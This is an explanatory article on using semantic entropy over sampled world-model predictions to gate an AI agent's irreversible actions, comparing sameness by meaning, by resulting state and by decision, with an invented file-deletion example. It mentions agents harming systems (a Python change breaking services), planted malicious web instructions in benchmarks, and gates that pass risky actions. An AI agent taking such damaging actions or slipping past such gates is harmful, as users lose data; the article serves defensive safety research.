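# When two predicted outcomes of an AI agent's action count as the same: meaning, resulting state and decision as criteria for semantic entropy

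## How disagreement among sampled predictions is measured before an agent acts

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as running a command, editing a file or sending a payment. Some of these actions are irreversible. One safeguard is to have a language model write an outcome prediction, a plain-text description of what an action would do, before the agent carries it out. The prediction may be wrong, and nobody learns the true outcome until the action has run. A partial remedy is to sample several predictions for the same action and measure how much they disagree. If they disagree widely, they are a poor basis for going ahead with the action.

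Semantic entropy measures how much sampled predictions of an action's outcome disagree. Computing it requires an equivalence criterion, which is a rule for deciding which predictions count as the same. For an agent, at least three criteria are reasonable. Two predictions may count as the same if they have the same meaning, so that each implies the other. They may also count as the same if they describe the same files, accounts and pages after the action, even if they differ in other ways, or if they lead to the same verdict on whether the action should go ahead. The choice of criterion can determine whether the same set of predictions appears to agree or disagree.

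### Predicting an outcome and gating the action

A language world model is a language model that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's action. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) defines it as a text generator that takes the system prompt, the interaction history and the agent's current action, and produces the next observation. The observation is what the environment would return, such as the terminal's output after a shell command, a tool's response to a call, or the next screen after a tap on a "Buy Now" button. In one of the paper's examples, an agent runs a Python script, and the model predicts the full error trace of a run that exhausts the machine's memory.

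The form of these predictions affects how easily they can be compared. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, distinguishes free prose from structured output such as a JSON record. Prose is easy for a language model to write, but it does little to guarantee that the description is complete or consistent. A structured record lists objects and effects in a form that a program can check. The survey also distinguishes models that predict the whole next state from models that predict only the change. Predicting only the change is attractive on the web, where a page may run to thousands of tokens and a click alters a handful of elements. Li and colleagues note that, whatever the form, a text environment rarely has a single correct description of what comes next, so two predictions can be worded differently and both be right.

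A prediction can stop an action only if there is a gate, a component that reads the prediction and then lets the action through, stops it or refers it to a person. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents SafePred, a working system of this kind for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its motivating example is an agent that sets up a Python project and changes the version of Python in the machine's base environment to get the code running. The code then runs, so a check on the immediate effect finds nothing wrong. But package managers and critical services depended on the old version, and the repair may involve reinstalling the system.

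SafePred first uses a language model to convert written safety documents into a list of policies, merging duplicates. At each step, the agent proposes an action. The world model receives the current state of the screen, the proposed action, the user's task, the policies, the last few steps and the agent's plan, and it writes two predictions. The short-term prediction covers the immediate change on the screen. The long-term prediction covers the effect on the whole task, for instance whether the action creates an irreversible obstacle. The world model then lists the policies that the predicted outcome would violate, and a fixed rule converts that list into a risk score. If the score is at or below a threshold, the agent may execute the action. Otherwise, the world model writes guidance about the risk, and the agent revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a set number of attempts.

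Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. OS-Harm is a benchmark of desktop tasks that covers planted malicious instructions and the agent's own misbehaviour. On it, the agent complied with the policies in 87.0% of tasks without a guardrail and 99.0% with SafePred. On WASP, where malicious instructions are planted in web pages, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. The agent also finished more of its tasks on both benchmarks, so the gain in compliance did not come from refusing tasks.

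SafePred draws only one prediction for each candidate action, so its gate cannot distinguish a prediction that the world model would repeat every time from one that the next draw would contradict. The gate sends rejected actions back to the agent and does not refer doubtful cases to a person.

How much this matters depends on how good the predictions are, and a later test of guardrails like SafePred gives some cause for worry. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran seven prediction models on recorded agent runs. A model could have high overall accuracy and still miss many of the risky steps, because most steps in a run are harmless. Several models detected a much smaller share of risky steps when they had to predict beyond the current action. In one recorded run, the agent received a prediction of zero risk and executed its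 action with no further check. Measuring disagreement across several predictions might justify the extra computation in such a case, but only if the world model's error varies from draw to draw.

The same experiments show the risk of using a measure that raises the alarm too readily. With the model Qwen3.5-27B, the ordinary gate raised the safety score on office-style digital tasks from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100, and task completion stayed above 82. When Zhao and colleagues inverted the content of the predictions, the safety score rose to 90.1, but task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few opportunities to break a rule. A disagreement score that counts every harmless difference in phrasing would push a gate toward a similar loss of task completion.

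### Semantic entropy in three steps

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy for question answering because language models assign probabilities to strings of text, whereas users care about what the strings mean. If a model's answers vary only between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", the model is uncertain only about wording, but the variation still raises an entropy computed over strings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used the measure to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily when the model answers the same question again.

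The computation has three steps:

1. Sample. Give the model the same input M times, with random sampling switched on, and keep all M outputs. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Cluster. Sort the outputs into groups whose members count as the same.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the probability of cluster k and the sum runs over all clusters.

There are two ways to obtain pₖ. The original method adds up the probabilities that the model assigned to the sampled strings in a cluster, where each string's probability is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens (words or pieces of words). In practice it also corrects for string length and rescales the totals so that they sum to one. The simpler, discrete version ignores these probabilities and uses the share of samples that fell into the cluster, so if four outputs out of ten did, pₖ is 0.4.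 *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) calls this version cluster-assignment entropy. The discrete version works with commercial models whose token probabilities are not available, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performs about as well as the original. The rest of the discussion uses shares.

H is zero when all samples fall in one cluster and reaches its maximum, log M, when each of the M samples forms its own cluster. For ten samples, that maximum is about 2.30 with natural logarithms. A gate could hold back any action for which H exceeds a threshold. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) describes this use of uncertainty for agents that transfer money or delete data, where the system abstains or defers to a human when uncertainty is high.

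The evidence that semantic entropy finds errors comes mostly from question answering. Across 30 combinations of task and model, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for an entropy that ignores shared meaning. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Farquhar and colleagues also state that the method does not help when a model is wrong in the same way every time. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the method takes five to ten times as much computation as a single answer. An agent's gate would need this extra computation for every action it checks, and the gated runs of Zhao and colleagues already used about 6.3 times as many tokens as ungated ones on digital tasks.

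### The rule that decides what counts as the same

The formula in step 3 uses only the cluster shares, so the disagreement it measures depends entirely on how step 2 grouped the predictions.

For step 2 to give a definite answer, the rule for sameness must be an equivalence relation. That means it is reflexive (every prediction is the same as itself), symmetric (if A is the same as B, then B is the same as A) and transitive (if A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C). Such a rule puts each prediction in any set into exactly one cluster, so the shares add up to one and H is well defined.

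Transitivity is the property that plausible rules most often lack. Suppose two predictions count as the same when their estimates of the disk space an action will free differ by less than 1 GB. A prediction of 2.0 GB matches one of 2.8 GB, and 2.8 GB matches 3.6 GB, but 2.0 GB does not match 3.6 GB. No clustering of these three is consistent with the rule. A program that compares each new prediction with the first member of each existing cluster returns one cluster if it reads the 2.8 GB prediction first, and two otherwise.

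If a rule gives each prediction a label and treats two predictions as the same exactly when their labels are identical, then sameness is always reflexive, symmetric and transitive, though the labels themselves may be wrong. Comparison by resulting state can work this way, with the predicted state as the label, and so can comparison by decision, with "go" or "no-go" as the label. Comparison by meaning has no such list of labels. In practice, a model judges whether the two texts in each pair imply each other, and those judgements are not guaranteed to be transitive.

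Kuhn and colleagues give an example of how much the entropy depends on which answers count as the same. Asked for the capital of France, a model produces three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", they form three clusters and the entropy is 0.94. If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the first two merge into a cluster with probability 0.9 and the entropy drops to 0.33, even though the probabilities of the individual strings are unchanged.

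Merging clusters never raises H, whatever their shares. Merging two clusters with shares p and q replaces −p log p − q log q with −(p + q) log(p + q), which cannot be larger because log(p + q) is at least as large as either log p or log q. A coarser criterion, one that only merges the clusters of another and never splits them, therefore never gives a higher measure of disagreement than the finer one. Whether the lost disagreement was noise or a warning depends on the task and cannot be determined from H.

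A criterion can also separate answers that should count as the same. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The clustering separated the full date from the year alone, so the entropy was high and the method flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation. They add that the separation would have been right in some contexts; a historian of the company, for example, may need the exact day.

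Ye and colleagues provide more direct evidence for agents by applying semantic entropy to function calls, the structured commands through which a language model operates a tool. In their initial experiments, clustering by mutual implication worked badly on such highly structured text, so they grouped two calls together only when the text matched exactly. With that rule, the entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.72 over eight models on the combined tasks. Exact matching is too strict, however, because two calls that differ only in spacing or argument order do the same thing. They improved the entropy-based scores further by comparing the parsed structure of the calls. All these versions computed entropy over clusters, and the gains came from criteria for sameness that suited function calls better.

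In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue that the text of an agent's actions is a bad guide to whether those actions are equivalent. Two different SQL database queries may return the same result, and two identical calls to a web service may return different results if the environment changed between them. Whether two steps in a web browser are equivalent depends on the agent's goal, which does not appear in the text of the steps. They conclude that semantic entropy over actions needs a task-specific equivalence relation, which standard models for judging textual implication do not supply.

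The survey's argument is about actions, and it is weaker for predicted outcomes because they can reveal some similarities and differences that the text of an action does not. Two SQL queries that would return the same table should receive matching predictions, however different the queries look. A call repeated after the environment has changed should receive a different prediction, provided the world model's input reflects the change.

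However, which differences matter still depends on the goal. Two predictions may agree on every file and differ on how long the operation takes, or agree on everything except whether a backup exists, and the predictions alone don't determine whether these differences matter. Variation among samples can also reflect real randomness in the environment, not only the model's ignorance, a complication that carries over from the survey. If a server fails every third request, a good world model should produce predictions that disagree.

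### An illustration: ten predictions for one clean-up script

The following invented example tests all three criteria. An agent proposes to run a script that will delete files older than 90 days from a shared folder. Before the script runs, a language world model predicts the outcome ten times. Each sample contains a sentence and a predicted listing of the files afterwards. The last column gives the verdict if that sample were true.

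| Sample | Sentence | Predicted file listing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | The script deletes only 12 old logs. | The 12 logs are gone. | Go |
| 3 | The script deletes only 12 old logs, which frees 2 GB. | The 12 logs are gone. | Go |
| 4, 5, 6 | The script deletes the old logs and a cache. | The logs and the cache are gone. | Go |
| 7 | The script clears every old file, including a signed contract. | The old files are gone from the folder; the contract is in the trash. | Go |
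| 8 | The script clears every old file, including a signed contract. | The old files are gone from the folder; the contract is permanently gone. | No-go |
| 9, 10 | The script deletes the old logs and writes a report. | The logs are gone and there is a new report file. | Go |

The verdicts are based on an owner who can do without old logs and a cache, does not mind an extra report, and would accept having to restore a contract from the trash. The owner would refuse only the permanent loss of the contract.

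Samples 7 and 8 have the same sentence but different listings, so comparing sentences alone misses the only difference that affects the decision. Samples 1 and 3 have identical listings, but their sentences differ by a remark about disk space. Samples 1 and 4 differ in both sentence and listing but have the same verdict.

A gate that draws a single prediction, as SafePred's does, would have a one in ten chance of drawing sample 8 from this set, and would let the script run if it drew any of the other nine. A gate that uses all ten predictions has more information, but sample 8 is still only one of the ten, and its effect on the entropy depends on which of the other nine the criterion groups together.

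## Same meaning: grouping predictions that entail each other

The usual test for whether two texts mean the same thing is bidirectional entailment, which requires each text to entail the other. "The script deletes the logs and the cache" entails "The script deletes the logs", because the second must be true if the first is. The second does not entail the first, so the two sentences differ in meaning under this test.

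### The clustering algorithm

To judge entailment, Kuhn and colleagues used a natural language inference (NLI) model, a fairly small language model trained to label an ordered pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Neutral means that the first text neither implies the second nor rules it out. Their algorithm is greedy, meaning that it places each sample in a group once and never moves it.

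1. The first sample starts the first cluster and becomes its representative.
2. The algorithm compares the next sample with the representative of each existing cluster. The NLI model labels each pair twice, once in each direction.
3. If both labels are "entailment", the sample joins that cluster.
4. If the sample matches no representative, it starts a new cluster and becomes its representative.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until every sample has a cluster.

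Grouping ten samples takes nine comparisons if they all match and 45 if they all differ. Kuhn and colleagues point out that these comparisons take little time relative to the sampling, since their NLI model compares two answers faster than the main language model generates a single token. Using one representative per cluster saves comparisons but assumes that sameness is transitive.

Entailment also depends on context. "Paris" alone does not entail "The capital of France is Paris", because a bare name asserts nothing, but it does when it answers "What is the capital of France?" Kuhn and colleagues therefore put the question in front of both answers before passing them to the NLI model. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, also tried using a large language model to judge entailment, with a prompt containing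 the question, the two answers and several worked examples.

For an agent, the question corresponds to the world model's input, which is the action and the current state of the environment. Including this input can change which predictions match. For example, "The script deletes only 12 old logs" does not by itself imply that the script frees 2 GB, but it does if the context lists those logs and their sizes add up to 2 GB. A small NLI model may well fail to do that addition.

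### Why the order of the samples can change the clusters

Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, so its judgements are not strictly transitive and the clusters might depend on the order of comparison. They saw no noticeable problem when they inspected their question-answering results. Predicted outcomes may be less forgiving, as these three texts illustrate:

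- V: The script deletes the old logs.
- D: The script deletes the old logs and the signed contract.
- K: The script deletes the old logs and keeps the signed contract.

A strict judge would separate all three. A more lenient judge might match V with both D and K, since V differs from each only in detail, but still separate D from K because they contradict each other. If V comes first, it becomes the representative, D and K both join it, and the entropy is zero. If D comes first, V joins D, K starts its own cluster, and the entropy is 0.64. The judgements are the same in both runs, but when V comes first, the algorithm never compares D with K, so it misses the contradiction about the contract.

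Some systems use a lenient judge on purpose. *VISTA* (2026), a method for auditing models that handle both images and text, uses a language model to judge entailment, with instructions to ignore differences in wording or level of detail. This prevents many needless splits between answers to a simple question. In the example above, though, the detail that the judge would ignore is the contract.

One way to remove the dependence on order is to compare every pair, link the pairs that match, and treat each connected group as a cluster. *VISTA* does this, and so does *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), which adopted the method because a language model's similarity judgements may be intransitive. However, V now always links D to K. Every greedy cluster lies inside a single connected group, because all its members match its representative. This method can therefore merge greedy clusters but not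 split them, so the entropy is never higher than with greedy clustering. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a study of the diversity of claims in language models' output, used a related rule that lets a claim join a cluster if it matches any one member, then broke up the larger clusters in a separate step.

For a gate, I think hiding a conflict every time is worse than hiding it in some orders.

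 A gate that has labels for all the pairs could instead run the greedy algorithm in several orders and use the highest entropy.

A wrong merge can also distort the entropy more than it would distort a simpler check. *Anchor and Check* (2026) compares other answers with one anchor answer, so a wrong merge matters there only if it involves the anchor. When entropy is calculated over ten samples, one wrong merge can change the size of several clusters.

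### How often the automatic judgements are right

Kuhn and colleagues checked their classifier against 300 hand-labelled samples from each of two question-answering datasets. It was right 92.7% of the time on one and about 95% on the other. When they made the output more random by raising the sampling temperature to 1.5, many answers became nonsensical and the classifier's accuracy fell to 61% on 100 judgements.

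Even at 92.7% accuracy, false alarms can be common. If all ten predictions mean the same thing and each comparison has an independent 7.3% chance of error, the chance that all nine comparisons are correct is only about one half. This is a rough estimate, because real errors are unlikely to be independent.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared each method's whole clustering of a language model's responses with one annotator's grouping by meaning. They used 131 questions with more than one correct answer, such as "Name a continent on Earth". The table gives two of their measures. Pairwise agreement is the share of response pairs for which the method and the annotator agree on whether the two responses mean the same thing. Normalized mutual information measures how much one clustering reveals about the other,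 and higher is better.

| Clustering method | Pairwise agreement, several meanings | Mutual information, several meanings | Pairwise agreement, one meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model, without the question | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Language model, with the question | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Text embeddings, narrow radius (0.05) | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Text embeddings, wide radius (0.15) | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.76 |

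"Several meanings" and "one meaning" refer to how the annotator grouped the responses to a question. The embedding methods turn each response into a vector and group nearby vectors, so their results depend heavily on how close vectors must be to be grouped together.

The last column is the most worrying for a gate. It covers questions where the annotator found only one meaning, so the correct entropy is zero and every disagreement with the annotator is a false split. On these questions, the NLI model wrongly separated about 11% of pairs and the language model about 20%. The evidence is limited because it comes from one annotator and from questions that can be answered in a few words.

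McCabe and colleagues note that false splits can raise the entropy. They also found that the discrete version tends to underestimate the entropy with only ten samples, because some meanings never appear among them. These errors work in opposite directions, but they don't necessarily cancel.

A better judge seems to matter more for longer texts. Tjandra and colleagues used semantic entropy to choose which questions a model should learn to decline, then scored the retrained model by its distance from one that answers everything correctly. For sentence-length answers, the average distance on familiar datasets was 0.364 with the large language model as judge and 0.411 with the NLI model. The model scored 0.380 without retraining, so retraining it with the NLI model as judge made it worse. For answers of a few words, the distances were almost the same with either judge, 0.428 and 0.427.

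### Factual equivalence instead of entailment

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* tests the comparison methods directly. One test used 1,000 pairs, each made up of the shortest and longest correct answers among 20 samples for the same question, such as "Charles Darwin" and "The Origin of Species was written by Charles Darwin, who published it in 1859". The NLI model gave these pairs an entailment probability of only 0.29 on average over the two directions.

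Another 1,000 pairs tested a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. Each pair had a correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed, for example from Charles Darwin to Alfred Wallace. The answers contradicted each other, but their average similarity was 0.91 out of a maximum of 1, because the vectors depended far more on the shared topic and wording than on the changed fact.

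The high score for contradictory answers is wrong under any sensible criterion, but the low score for short and long answers is partly correct as a judgement of entailment, because "Charles Darwin" does not imply that the book appeared in 1859. The two answers are equivalent because the question asked only for the author. The study therefore proposes a coarser criterion, agreement on the fact in question, as well as a more accurate tool.

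Its replacement is a sentence encoder that reads the question along with each answer. The training data come from 1,720 questions for which a language model had produced at least two correct answers and one incorrect one. Each training example contains two correct answers, *a* and *p*, and an incorrect answer *n* to the same question. If *s* is the similarity of two answers, training minimizes

max(0, s(a, n) − s(a, p) + 0.2).

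The loss is zero when the two correct answers are more similar to each other than to the incorrect one by at least 0.2. All three answers address the same question, so topic does little to separate them. On the diagnostic pairs, the trained encoder gave the short and long correct answers a similarity of 0.80 and the contradictory answers a similarity of 0.45.

The researchers put this encoder into seven existing uncertainty measures and tested each on 18 combinations of model and dataset. Performance improved in 120 of the 126 cases. The mean AUROC of the best measure rose from 0.68 to 0.76, and that of semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726. The 0.610 is well below the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported with other models and datasets. One possible reason is that the newer study did not limit the length or form of the answers, so they varied more in how much they included. Agents'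 outcome predictions may vary in the same way.

The trained encoder still needs a similarity cut-off above which two predictions count as the same. The study used 0.5, and AUROC for the discrete version of semantic entropy rose steadily from 0.656 at a cut-off of 0.3 to 0.751 at 0.7. Like a tolerance of 1 GB in disk space, a similarity cut-off is not transitive, so the order of the samples can still affect the grouping.

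A more serious difficulty is that the training data relies on the assumption that all correct answers to a question are equivalent. This is reasonable when the question asks for one fact. But an outcome prediction may describe many effects, so two predictions can both be true when only one mentions that a contract will be lost. If both were labelled correct in the training data, the encoder would learn to treat that omission as unimportant.

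### Meaning applied to the clean-up script

If the judge of mutual entailment makes no errors and the context gives no file sizes, the sentences in the ten predictions for the clean-up script form five clusters: samples 1 and 2; sample 3; samples 4, 5 and 6; samples 7 and 8; and samples 9 and 10. The clusters contain 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 of the samples, so the entropy is 1.56 out of a possible 2.30.

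Sample 3 entails samples 1 and 2, but they do not entail it, so its harmless remark about disk space puts it in a separate cluster and adds 0.19 to the entropy. Samples 7 and 8 share a cluster because their sentences match, even though their listings disagree about the contract, which is the difference that matters most to the owner. Merging them lowers the entropy by 0.14, so the total is close to what it would have been without either effect.

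Comparing the full text of each prediction, including the listing, would separate samples 7 and 8, but any incidental difference in a listing could then split a cluster too. Some tools also handle structured text poorly. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found in *Functional Entropy* that, on program code, NLI models put most responses into one cluster even when the programs did different things.

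### An omitted consequence is not a denied one

Even with a perfect judge, bidirectional entailment does not distinguish a prediction that leaves an outcome open from one that rules it out. V, "The script deletes the old logs", is true whether or not the script also deletes the contract, while K rules out the contract's deletion. An NLI model should therefore label the step from V to D as neutral and the step from K to D as a contradiction. The clustering algorithm discards this difference because either label is enough to keep two texts apart.

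If nine out of ten predictions match V and one matches D, the entropy is 0.33, the same as if nine match K and one matches D. But in the first case the only prediction that covers the contract is that the script deletes it, whereas in the second the contract survives in nine predictions. An owner would want to know which case applied before allowing the script to run.

One-way entailment supplies much of the missing information. D entails V but V does not entail D, which indicates that the two are compatible and that D is more complete, or at least more specific. A worked example in the prompt of Tjandra and colleagues has this form. The answer "He met a pie-man" does not entail an answer that lists a pie-man, a horse, a cow and a fox, so the correct label is neutral. The extra animals are probably mistakes in a quiz answer, but extra items in an outcome prediction could be the files that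 the user is about to lose.

Merging two predictions whenever either entails the other would correctly group sample 3 with samples 1 and 2, but it would also match V with both D and K. The rule would therefore be intransitive even with a perfect judge, and a vague prediction could join two that contradict each other. It is safer to leave the clusters unchanged and use one-way entailment to have the gate check what the longer prediction adds. The gate can ignore an added remark about disk space, but if the addition is that a contract would be deleted, it can sample more predictions that address the contract specifically.

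Farquhar and colleagues noted that equivalence is harder to apply to long texts, whose many statements may agree only in part, so they used a related method for these. They broke biographies into individual factual claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim. For the clean-up script, one such question might be "What happens to the signed contract?", which V would no longer answer adequately.

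This makes answers comparable, but it requires several more samples for every claim. It also checks only claims that appear in the original text. If the gate breaks down only one prediction and that prediction omits the contract, no question will cover it. Drawing the claims from all ten predictions would help, but a consequence that none of them includes would still go unchecked.

### What the criterion does not require

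Grouping by meaning needs little preparation, which is the main argument for it. Comparing predicted states requires a list of the variables to compare, such as files, accounts or page elements, and a way to extract them from each prediction. Comparing decisions requires a statement of which outcomes the user would accept. Bidirectional entailment requires only the texts, their context and a general-purpose judge, so a gate can use it on a tool that the gate's designers have never seen.

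Farquhar and colleagues make a similar case for semantic entropy in question answering, where it worked without prior knowledge of the task or labelled examples of errors, across subjects from trivia to the life sciences. A method trained on labelled examples did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset. These results do not extend directly to outcome predictions, but needing no task knowledge or labelled errors is useful there too, because an agent with access to a shell, a browser and a mailbox can take actions whose effects no fixed list of variables covers. For example, a message that will offend a customer may change the same database fields as a polite one.

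Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, object that sameness of meaning is sometimes the wrong thing to measure. They describe a model that is fully certain of an answer and of many supporting facts, each enough to justify the answer. The model includes different facts in each response, so few of its responses entail one another. Semantic entropy is therefore very high, as it would be if the model had no idea of the answer.

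The same thing can happen before an action. A model might predict ten times that a deletion will cause no lasting loss, but give a different reason each time. The reasons might include that a nightly backup exists, that the folder is a test copy, or that another server holds the same files, and all ten may be true. Under bidirectional entailment, each prediction forms its own cluster, and the entropy is at its maximum of 2.30. The entropy would be the same if the model predicted the destruction of a different file each time.

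A more accurate judge would not solve this problem, because the ten predictions do differ in meaning. A lenient judge might overlook an occasional extra reason, but a perfect one would separate the predictions every time. Wang and Holmes instead score responses by how well they would serve the user, which requires a statement of values that grouping by meaning does not need.

It takes less work to ask the world model for short predictions with no explanation. McCabe and colleagues, following earlier work, asked for answers in a single brief but complete sentence. Doing the same for outcome predictions would remove many of the varying reasons, but a single sentence also has less room for side effects, so more predictions would, like V, leave open what happens to the contract.

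## Same resulting state: grouping predictions by what would change in the environment

Under state equivalence, two predictions count as the same if they give the same values, after the action, for the environment variables chosen for comparison. A gate that uses this criterion compares structured records of the environment instead of sentences about it, so differences in wording matter less.

Let s(y) be the state that a prediction y describes, and let f be a function that takes a state and returns only the variables to compare. Predictions y and y′ are state equivalent when

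f(s(y)) = f(s(y′)).

Because f(s(y)) is a label, the order of the samples doesn't affect the clusters, and comparing labels requires no judge. The difficult judgements come earlier, in extracting s(y) from the prediction and choosing f. Adding a variable to f can split clusters but never merge them, so it never lowers the entropy.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) uses a format that makes s(y) easy to read. A language model receives the current state of a simulated system, a tool call and the tool's code. It writes the text that the tool would return and a list of changes, each adding, modifying or deleting one value. A program applies the list to the current state to get the predicted state. Comparing the resulting states is better than comparing the lists, because different lists can produce the same state. For example, if a date in a booking calendar is already blocked, a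 list that blocks it and an empty list lead to the same calendar.

### The text an action returns and the state it leaves

Many tools return a short message that reveals little about what the call changed. Liu and colleagues therefore score the predicted text and the predicted state separately, as Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) note in *GLOBEBENCH* when comparing that test with their own later benchmark of the same ability. Liu and colleagues test seven language models on 400 tool calls from 167 simulated systems. They count a text or a state as correct only if it exactly matches the result of running the tool.

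The two scores can differ widely. On calls that change exactly five values, the model GLM-5 predicted the text correctly 90% of the time and the state 2% of the time. Liu and colleagues found that, for four of the models, 50% to 64% of the wrong state predictions on calls with three or more changes came with perfectly correct text.

One of these calls verifies a one-time password and should update five values in three parts of the system's records. Six of the seven models predicted the returned text exactly, but none predicted the resulting state correctly. Grouping the seven predictions by text gives clusters of six and one, with an entropy of 0.41. Grouping them by state gives one cluster of three and four single predictions, with an entropy of 1.48. Each prediction comes from a different model, whereas semantic entropy is normally computed over repeated samples from one model, but the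 example still shows how much predictions with identical text can disagree about the state.

Text can also differ when the state does not. On calls that should fail, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted the state correctly every time but matched the text only 15% of the time, mostly because it wrote the error message without the structure around it. A gate that compared returned text could count this difference in format as uncertainty about the outcome.

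State equivalence has the opposite weakness when an action only reads data. Looking up an account balance changes nothing, so ten predictions of ten different balances form one cluster and the entropy is zero. On calls that succeeded without changing anything, the seven models predicted the state correctly at least 97.5% of the time, but the returned text only 62.5% to 85% of the time. This is acceptable if the gate is meant only to prevent damage. If the agent will use the balance to decide how much to pay, the gate should also compare the returned text.

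### Choosing the variables

Clock times and generated identifiers are the clearest candidates to leave out, because a model can predict them only by luck. In the password example, no model got the timestamp right. Qwen3.5 predicted the other four values correctly and predicted that the timestamp would change, but wrote the wrong time. At least four of the other models predicted no change to the timestamp. If f records only whether the timestamp changed, Qwen3.5's prediction becomes correct and still differs from theirs. Similarly, f can replace each new identifier with a placeholder while keeping the links between records.

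Sometimes the time itself matters, such as whether an access key expires in an hour or in a year. Rounding the predicted expiry to the nearest day keeps that difference and removes the noise. Rounding gives each prediction a label, so the grouping is transitive, unlike grouping by a tolerance. However, two almost identical times on either side of a rounding boundary get different labels.

Whether f should ignore row order depends on the data. Most database tables have no meaningful order, so f can sort the rows before comparing them, but sorting a queue of jobs would hide which job runs first. The automatic grader of Saban and colleagues has a separate list of permitted differences for each task, which in effect gives each task its own f. It ignores reordered keys in a JSON record where the task allows that, and rejects a prediction that changes an order that matters.

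Some variables never appear in the output. In one of their tasks, a business system allows a request only if its sponsors' weighted votes reach a threshold. The weights depend on a stored number that earlier actions set or change 49 times and that the system never prints. GPT-6 Astra calculated the correct value, 89, and predicted that the system would allow the first request. Grok 4.6 calculated 262, applied the same formulas correctly and predicted a refusal. If f covers only what the system displays, predictions with different values for this number can count as the same even though the system would behave differently later. Including the number in f helps only if the world model states it, so the prompt needs an instruction to do so.

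An action can also change things that its command does not name, such as the orders attached to a customer record that it deletes. On average, the 20 models that Saban and colleagues tested succeeded on 43.5% of tasks where the action changed nothing, about 27% where it changed only things the command named, and 5.1% where it also changed other things. The wider range of changes may not be the only reason for the drop, since almost all the tasks in the last group are long audits with hidden variables. Success was 52% on the 24 tasks in that group for which the researchers measured the effect by comparing the state before and after. Whatever the reason for the drop, an f that covers only the objects in the command would leave these side effects out of the comparison.

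Messages are hard to compare by resulting state because their effects lie outside the environment. One prediction might be that a script emails a client and then deletes its copy from the Sent folder, and another that it emails nobody. The mailbox ends up the same in both, but in the first the client has received an email. The state must therefore include a log of what has left the system, including messages, payments and calls to outside services, as well as a snapshot of the mailbox.

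### What happens when f is too strict or too loose

If f leaves out no variables, two predictions count as the same only when they are identical, so nearly every prediction forms its own cluster. For any action that creates a record, a single unpredictable identifier is enough to give ten samples the maximum entropy of 2.30. Safe and dangerous actions of this kind then get the same score, so the score cannot rank them and its AUROC would be 0.5.

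Fields that are easy to predict can split samples into separate clusters too, if there are many of them. If a state has 20 unimportant fields and each sample has an independent 5% chance of getting each one wrong, only about 36% of the samples would have all 20 right. The others would scatter over many small clusters even if they agreed on everything important.

An f that leaves out too much is harder to notice, because it produces low entropy and no false alarms. If f records which files remain in a folder but not where the others went, a file in the trash and a permanently deleted file count as the same state. The variables f needs to record depend on the action. File permissions rarely matter when a script renames photographs but matter a great deal when it publishes a folder on the web.

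*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a method that trains a language model to predict what the environment will return next, deliberately leaving out surface detail. On ALFWorld, a text-based game about household tasks, the method rewards the model when the vectors for the predicted and real texts are close enough, so the wording doesn't have to match exactly. The trained model learned to write "a knife" where the game would write a numbered name such as "knife 2".

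Leaving out the number seems harmless when a kitchen's spoons are interchangeable, but it is less clear whether a knife and a butter knife are. In one example, the task was to put a knife on a side table. The model predicted that the countertop would hold a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork, but the real countertop had two butter knives and nothing the game listed as a knife. Whether the prediction counts as correct depends on whether a butter knife would complete the task.

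For τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the researchers went further and replaced the database values in tool responses with their types, so a customer's name became "string". This kept the model from memorising customer data while still teaching it which fields each tool returns. The same f would be dangerous in a gate, because a refund of $20 and a refund of $20,000 would both become "number".

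The researchers also found that vectors are poor for comparing structured records, since one missing key or value may barely change the distance. When they switched to a measure of word overlap for tool responses, the trained agent's average success rate was 38.8%, compared with 34.7% with vectors alone. In a separate check, human annotators accepted a missing or wrong detail only if it would not affect the agent's next decision. They accepted 67% of the trained model's predictions on ALFWorld and 61% on τ²-Bench. On larger samples, 76% and 74% had passed under the automatic reward, which suggests that some of those predictions contained errors that would affect the next decision.

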